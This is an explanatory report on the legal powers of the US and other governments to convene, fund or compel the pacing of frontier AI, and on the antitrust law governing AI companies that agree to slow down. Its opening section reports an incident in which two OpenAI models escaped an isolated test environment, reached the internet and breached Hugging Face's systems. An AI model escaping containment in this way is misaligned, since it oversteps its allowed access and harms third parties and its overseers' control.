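# Government powers to convene and sponsor international coordination on frontier AI development

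## What governments are asked to do, and where their legal power comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of those companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast capabilities advance, which may mean slowing but need not mean stopping. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their own successors. The signers argued that the leading companies believe they are close to automating this research, that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control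 the results, and that competition deters every company and country from slowing down alone.

### The statement and its signers

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,134 signers on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous people. A day later, thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave a total of 1,224. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

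Andrew Trask counted 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4% of the three companies' staff, in a tally reprinted by thezvi. The percentage is rough because Trask searched the signature page for company names and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. thezvi notes the absence of Elon Musk's xAI, and names only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that endorsed the statement. OpenAI expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

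The statement came a week after OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which two of its models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

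Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the breach with the companies' wish for government help. The experts she cites think that no company can credibly slow down by itself, and that the companies want a neutral party to check that everyone has slowed. In their joint text, however, the signers do not mention the breach or ask any company to slow down now. They name no agency, statute, budget or partner country, and the only existing work they mention is the monitoring of frontier model releases.

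People with different aims could therefore sign. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI put stronger domestic transparency first, followed by verifiable coordination between countries, while his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. thezvi defends the vague wording as necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a comment that thezvi reprints, complains that the wording plays down the danger. The vagueness creates a more practical problem for governments, because "support" could mean several things that the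 law treats differently.

### Four kinds of action

A government can convene companies or states, bringing them together to talk or make promises without paying for or ordering anything. It can sponsor their joint work with money, computing power or staff. It can also sponsor that work by giving it legal protection, which needs a different legal basis from funding. Or it can compel a company to act or refrain from acting, under threat of a legal penalty.

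A government needs almost no legal basis to convene a meeting. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports. He needed nobody's permission to invite them, but they were free to decline. Even with the president present, competitors who agreed to hold back their products would be subject to antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

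The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and federal law confines that money to the purposes for which Congress provided it. Officials would therefore look for an existing purpose broad enough to cover the work, such as AI research or measurement standards. The appropriation would not have to mention "pacing". A current budget might cover a few staff and some time on a government computer, but it would not cover a laboratory with a ten-year programme. The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to promise money that Congress has not yet provided.

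Companies need a statute to protect them from antitrust suits because a Justice Department promise not to sue would not bind state attorneys general or private parties, who can bring federal antitrust claims of their own. Congress can provide that protection, as it did in the Defense Production Act for certain government-sponsored agreements. Amodei asked for a limited antitrust exemption in a September 2026 essay.

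Governments also need a statute to compel companies to act, and existing laws already give the US government considerable power. Trump responded to Amodei's essay by claiming vast criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. He was partly right. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud where people use AI to break into computers. Export controls have had more direct effects. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with them. But Congress did not write any of these laws to control the pace of AI research, and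 a company that trains a more capable model in the US for its own use may fall outside all of them.

### What a US president can do without Congress

Where a statute is missing or doubtful, the argument turns to the president's own constitutional powers. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills in order to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Later courts have leaned most heavily on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who made the president's power depend on what Congress has done about the same subject:

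- If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. It includes everything the Constitution gives the president plus everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president can rely only on independent constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the two branches may share authority and in which inaction by Congress sometimes invites the president to act.
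- If the action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson held that Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had set out other procedures for seizing property but not the one he used. An order to stop a training run would closely resemble Truman's, since a president would again be taking control of private domestic production for national security reasons. If the order rested on an existing statute, the dispute would be about the statute's scope. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance, so relying on an old statute would be risky. If no statute applied, the company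 would argue that Congress had withheld the power by legislating on exports and defence production but not on training.

The Constitution gives the president the leading role in dealing with foreign governments, so even a president who could not order an American company to slow AI development could open talks with China about slowing it.

An executive order is a directive to officials within the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. It cites the authority on which the president relies and does not enlarge any of these powers. For example, on the day of the September lunch, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute,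 imposes no duty on private parties and has no penalty. In October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who keeps using the old term "THE ENEMY", again without a penalty.

For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". The definition in federal law, which CounselStack's *Definitions* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes spam filters as well as frontier models. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress can adopt. The Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A US official who writes "super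 intelligence" may mean an ordinary chatbot, whereas researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes.

### Forms of international commitment

A US president who wants an understanding with other countries can choose among several forms, which differ in who must consent at home and whether breaking a promise violates international law.

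| Form | Consent needed in the United States | Binding in international law? | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | New START, 2010 (limits on US and Russian nuclear weapons) |
| Executive agreement with Congress's approval | Majorities in both houses, before or after signature | Yes | SALT I interim agreement, 1972 (limits on US and Soviet missiles) |
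| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None beyond the president, who must stay within presidential powers | Yes | Algiers Accords, 1981 (release of US hostages in Iran) |
| Political commitment | None beyond the president | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

A political commitment is the quickest of these to make and can be very detailed. The Iran deal ran to well over a hundred pages with its annexes and gave international inspectors a large role. But it was also easy to leave, and Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 without asking Congress. A treaty is more durable, although presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences.

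Congress has narrowed the choice for some subjects. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the government can accept an obligation to limit US armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with further legislation. A binding agreement that restricted military AI systems could fall under that rule. It is much less clear whether limits on commercial models would, even though armed forces use some of the same models.

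A binding agreement with another country also may not be enforceable in US courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation does not automatically become law that US courts enforce, and that the president cannot make it so by memorandum. Some treaties take effect directly, but many need a statute to carry them out. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court did let the president suspend private claims against Iran under the Algiers Accords, relying in part on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. No comparable history exists for limits on AI training. A president who promised China that American companies would slow down would probably still need Congress to make them do it.

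Neither party could easily do that alone in Congress. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so one that Trump submitted with the support of all 44 Republicans would still need 23 Democrats. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Democrats will have neither 60 senators nor two-thirds of either house.

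### Reporting to Congress and advice from outsiders

Congress has a right to learn about international commitments on which it does not vote. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the texts of binding agreements other than treaties, but not political commitments, however important. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 closed much of that gap. The Secretary must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly report that lists new agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments", includes the texts of those that have taken effect, and describes the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish the texts within 120 days, with some exceptions, including classified material.

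A non-binding instrument must be reported to Congress if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. A written understanding with China on the pace of AI development would almost certainly meet that test. The Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between the two militaries could stay out of the monthly report. Congress can hold hearings or withhold money after reading a text, but the Act gives it no vote on whether the commitment takes effect.

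The Federal Advisory Committee Act, also from 1972, applies when the president or an agency establishes or uses a group to obtain collective advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. The group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and a federal officer must oversee its work. It must announce its meetings and normally open them to the public, though it can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress created by statute, is one such group.

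People who give officials only their individual opinions do not form an advisory committee, so a lunch with two dozen executives probably doesn't count as one. A standing panel of the same executives probably would if it drafted joint recommendations on pacing at the Commerce Department's request. Companies can also set up their own body. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read the word "utilized" narrowly and held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on judicial candidates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a new industry body for safety standards in September 2026, according to Reporter.gr. If they founded and ran it themselves, it could probably advise the government in private, because the Act would give the public no right to attend.

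### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty. The states have kept the rest, including responsibility for national security. The EU's AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise rules for the single market, so it covers American companies that sell in Europe but not military uses. For most international agreements, the Council, where the national governments sit, authorises the talks, the Commission negotiates, and the Council concludes the agreement. The European Parliament must consent to many of the important ones. The EU can therefore compel companies within its market fairly easily, but it would need its member states for any agreement that touched on defence.

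British ministers can negotiate and ratify treaties without a statute, under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that the Crown once exercised personally. Since 2010 they have normally had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. Ministers cannot use the prerogative to change domestic law or create an offence, so a government that had signed an agreement on the pace of AI development would still need an Act of Parliament, or powers under an existing one, to impose it on a company. A government with a secure majority in the Commons can usually get such legislation passed, while a US president often cannot.

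In China, the State Council, the central government, concludes agreements with other states, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies the important ones. But the Communist Party directs the state bodies that would have to consent. It also has organisations inside private companies, which company law requires the companies to accommodate. Regulators can summon executives for talks, and a company would take a risk by ignoring the conclusions even if no formal order followed. The distinction between convening companies and compelling them is therefore much less clear than in the United States. The Chinese government could more easily make a Chinese company keep a promise about the pace of AI development, though foreign governments would have more trouble telling whether the company or the state had made that promise.

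## The companies' request for permission to coordinate under antitrust law

American companies that promised one another to slow down would risk violating section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits many agreements between competitors whatever their motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this problem in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026 and asked the government for a way around it.

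### Amodei's three steps and the waiver

Amodei argued that AI systems are shortening the time between one generation of models and the next, that safety research is falling behind, and that the Hugging Face breach showed how weak the existing safeguards are. The law firm Holland & Knight, in a guide for companies that might join a pacing agreement, describes the three steps he proposed:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators, from organisations such as METR, work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. They check that the company follows its safety procedures, report incidents as they happen and assess how its models behave. Amodei compares them with the federal supervisors who work inside large banks.
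2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to development. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, for example, it would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI.
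3. Coordination extends to non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately because it didn't need competitors' consent to let them in. The antitrust problem arises when companies set limits together. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

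A waiver for conversations is narrower than the plan it is supposed to make possible. It would let the companies exchange information, but a joint cap on computing power is an agreement about what to build. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Only Congress could grant an exemption that also bound private plaintiffs.

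Amodei preferred regulation in any case. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as saying that rules for all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace AI development because they would also cover unwilling companies.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only where two or more parties have agreed on something. A company that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, even if it hopes that its rivals will follow. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a 30 November post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Antitrust law allowed this delay, provided Anthropic had not agreed on it with its rivals.

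Four subscribers to AI services claim that there was such a deal. On 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They say the companies reached the illegal agreement mostly on 12 September, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also say slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the July employee statement as an early sign of coordination.

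The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down individually. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would restrict competition, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The July statement is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

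The endorsements are not much stronger. Nobody publicly set a date, a limit or a way of checking compliance, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint must give facts that suggest an actual agreement rather than rivals independently acting the same way. Even so, private plaintiffs sued over an essay and some posts within six days. A company that lost would have to pay three times the damage plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. The Justice Department can also prosecute the clearest violations, such as price fixing, as felonies, with up to ten years in prison for individuals.

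### When an agreement is illegal

Read literally, section 1 of the Sherman Act would ban every business contract, because every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore read it to prohibit only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them regardless of their effects or the parties' reasons, so proof of fair prices or good intentions is no defense. Courts treat price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and restricting output this way because judges have learned from long experience that such agreements between competitors almost always do harm.

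Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The companies can then show a benefit to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have obtained the benefit with a less restrictive agreement. These cases take years and are expensive, but defendants win most of them.

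A restriction that would be illegal per se on its own can be judged under the more lenient rule of reason if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a real collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. The doctrine goes back to *Addyston Pipe*, an 1898 appeals court decision. Two companies that open a joint laboratory, for instance, can usually agree not to use each other's secrets outside it. For AI companies, a joint testing programme might justify an agreement that no company releases a model while the others are still testing it. An agreement to stop building models would be hard to justify this way, because stopping would be the main purpose of the arrangement.

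### Why safety and official encouragement are weak defences

The companies would argue that a slowdown protects the public. The main obstacle to that argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the safety claim was true. It held that under the rule of reason, courts consider how a restraint affects competition, not whether competition is good, and it called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

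The Court ruled similarly in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Court found a per se violation however worthy their cause. An appeals court was more flexible in 1993, when it told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement on financial aid among elite universities. But in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college sports officials wanted special treatment for their social aims, and the Supreme Court unanimously told them to take the matter to Congress.

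AI companies might argue that common safety rules benefit competition because customers cannot inspect a frontier model, so shared rules would make frontier models as a whole more trustworthy and increase demand. That argument could work for a testing standard, but it fits very badly with an agreement to stop development. There, the companies would be claiming that competition makes them build too fast, which is close to what the engineers said about price.

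Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, acknowledges that courts might be more charitable because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any transaction. He doubts that a company's general counsel would want to spend years in court to learn whether they would be.

Approval from officials would not be enough either. In 1935 and 1936 major oil companies bought surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep prices from falling, and at their trial they pointed out that federal officials had known of the programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). It said the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programme or tacitly approved it, because Congress had set out an exact procedure for obtaining immunity in the National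 Industrial Recovery Act and the companies had not used it.

So if a president told chief executives that they should slow down, and they agreed among themselves to do so, the president's request would not give them an antitrust defence, even if federal prosecutors did not prosecute them. The modern equivalent of the procedure that the oil companies ignored is a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a statutory defence.

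### Existing routes and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for research and later extended to production, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than triple that amount. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that joint safety research could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes promises to stay out of other research, and a training pause would amount to such a promise. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that the Act suits formal ventures with contracts, while a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw wants to call someone at another company the same day.

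A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the Department states whether it currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares civil enforcement with the Department, gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer health-related requests within seven days. The greater weakness is that a letter covers only the plan in the request and does not bind anyone outside the Department.

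The agencies have also reassured companies more broadly. In April 2014, after lawyers had advised companies not to tell competitors about cyberattacks, the Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Their statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It does not cover exchanges of prices or production plans, and it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates, according to an October 2026 analysis on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles.

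Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing this kind of information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate the antitrust laws. Unlike the 2014 statement, the Act binds private plaintiffs. Felstead sees some merit in reading it to cover safety research shared between AI companies, while Just Security argues that it does not cover the new risks. The Act must also be renewed periodically, and ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) lists renewal among the provisions of a draft House bill of June 2026.

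Until December 2024, companies could consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies published in 2000. These included "safety zones" for ventures the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have been far too large to qualify for that zone, and it never covered agreements that are illegal per se. But the guidelines explained how officials would assess a collaboration. The agencies withdrew them as outdated without a replacement, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chairman.

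### Three agreements under the law

Suppose the leading frontier companies make three agreements: to tell one another about vulnerabilities, to put every model through a common test before release, and to halt large training runs for six months.

The agreement on vulnerabilities is almost certainly lawful. A company might tell the others that a certain kind of prompt defeats its safeguards, and how it fixed the problem. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason unless they serve a cartel, and this exchange leaves every company free to build and sell what it likes. The danger is that engineers might also reveal release plans. A flaw in a company's next model is technical information, but if an engineer adds that the company will therefore not release the model before March, competitors learn how long they can safely take to release their own. Sensible lawyers would limit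 what engineers may discuss and keep sales staff out of the meetings.

Whether a common test is lawful depends on what happens to a model that fails it. Competitors often agree on technical standards, and courts generally apply the rule of reason because standards can help buyers. Courts have also seen standards abused, as in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), where steel companies packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival's plastic product. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. AI companies would therefore do better to let independent experts write the test and open it to smaller developers on equal terms.

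If each company then decided for itself whether to release a model that had failed testing, the antitrust risk would be modest. A promise among the companies not to release such a model would restrict output, though they could argue that the promise was ancillary to the testing. The risk would be much greater if they also persuaded cloud providers to refuse untested models, since that would look like a boycott of competitors. Even an agreement that seems to help the government can raise antitrust concerns. Just Security gives the example of companies that would like to offer officials more than 30 days' access to a model before release. None wants to be the only one to wait, but an agreement to wait together would delay all their products.

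The six-month halt carries by far the most risk. The companies would be agreeing not to develop the products on which they compete, and they would have no joint project to which that promise could be ancillary. Their best argument against per se treatment is that judges reserve it for restraints they know well, and no court has heard a case about an AI pause. But the government has challenged an agreement to slow down technology before. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial, so the case left no ruling on whether such an agreement is illegal per se.

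Better design would reduce the antitrust risk only a little. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and the others stop work on similar models. He considers it more defensible if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor instead of with its competitors. But one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A lasting pause needs commitments, notice, inspection and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each to prove that the companies had agreed.

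### The dispute over an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials mostly answer that safety work needs no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same years, wrote that laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Their view implies that a company with an unsafe model should hold it back whatever its competitors are doing, because it would be liable for the harm.

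Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, was running the Antitrust Division in the autumn of 2026. He too thought the existing framework was sufficient, and he cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. He said anyone from a frontier company who brought the Department a concern "would get a meeting".

Ferguson also questioned the companies' motives. The Indian Express reports that, speaking for himself at Georgetown University on 15 September, he said he was very alarmed that companies were asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, made the same complaint. If the technology is as consequential as its makers believe, he wrote, a few commercially aligned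 companies should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. His post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), described the two companies as a duopoly that sets the frontier and needs nobody's permission. He thought they had commercial reasons to be careful anyway, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers want predictable products. His argument is legally sound if each company slows down alone. But Sacks also suggested that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies to agree not to build it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes such an agreement legally risky, and his post would give the companies no more protection than the oil companies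 had in 1940.

OpenAI did not fully support Anthropic's request. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the three needed no waiver to discuss it. But Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, told Congress that antitrust concerns had limited its members' discussions of distillation, in which Chinese developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones. He said the members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

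Meserole's testimony is the most specific evidence that the law deters useful cooperation, though it comes from a body whose members would benefit from an exemption. Companies may also keep quiet for other reasons, such as trade secrets and personal rivalries. Lehane's remark suggests that lawyers will approve a great deal once a chief executive wants it.

Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He accepts that competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of a concentrated industry, so he proposes a narrow mechanism. Congress could amend the 1984 Act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, or it could pass a new law like the one for cybersecurity. He thinks Congress could more simply order developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Amodei's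 second essay, published at the end of November, moved in that direction with five principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He also warned against trusting "self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Most of the unnamed antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, opposed an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw guidance that is no longer useful. The same contributor doubted that, after *Professional Engineers*, the agencies could lawfully weigh safety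 against harm to competition. If that is right, guidance can confirm that companies may share information about vulnerabilities, but it cannot make a joint halt legal.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. Kanter, Woodward and Lehane are right that competitors may hold talks and share technical information, but none of them has said that competitors may agree to stop training.

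### Guidance and bills since the request

The agencies had begun to replace the withdrawn guidelines before Amodei wrote. They asked for public comments, and several organisations, including the research institute RAND, urged them to address AI safety. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Woodward said that the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety. Neither the new guidelines nor the AI safety guidance appears to have been published by early December.

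Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July with two House members, one from each party. It would protect companies that share information or help one another against listed dangers. These include AI that helps to make biological or nuclear weapons, theft of models by China or Russia, a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers. Just Security reports that the bill would even protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing a model. Its contributors on the subject belong to an institute that advised on the bill.

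A six-month halt could therefore qualify, under strict conditions. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they began, and the Department could still ask a court to stop them. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed danger. Exclusive purpose could be hard to prove, because a halt also saves money and protects whichever company is ahead. A plaintiff would search the companies' emails for evidence that employees had considered these benefits.

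Some senators also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted a waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Neither proposal appears to have become law by the end of November. Congress passed its exemption for cybersecurity 20 months after the agencies issued their statement on it, and the agencies have not yet issued a statement on AI safety.

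### Competition law outside the United States

An American exemption would not bind the competition authorities of other countries where the companies sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's equivalent of section 1, expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission can apply it to foreign companies whose agreement affects competition in Europe and can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

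The closest precedent concerns diesel cars. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded between 2009 and 2014 on systems that clean exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Their engineers had agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should go between refills. This assured each company that no competitor would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. Volkswagen and BMW paid €875 million between them. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

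The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets, and it reduced the fines because the question was new. AI companies could not count on the same leniency. They could argue that a pause would hold back a technology that might endanger the public, unlike the one the carmakers held back, which protected it. That difference would matter if they asked for an exemption under Article 101(3), which allows restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. But the restriction must also be indispensable, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A halt by all the leading developers would probably fail the last condition.

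The decision is more encouraging for modest cooperation. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' common standards for the AdBlue filler neck and fluid quality, which resemble a shared safety test more than a training halt. The Commission offers informal guidance on new questions, so the companies could ask in Brussels as well as in Washington. They would also need answers from the United Kingdom and other large markets. China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, so a Chinese company that joined a pause without its government's approval would be taking a legal risk at home.

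## Government-sponsored agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competing companies, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Administrations have used section 708 for ships, medical supplies and nuclear fuel, but apparently never for AI development.

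### How the government approves an agreement

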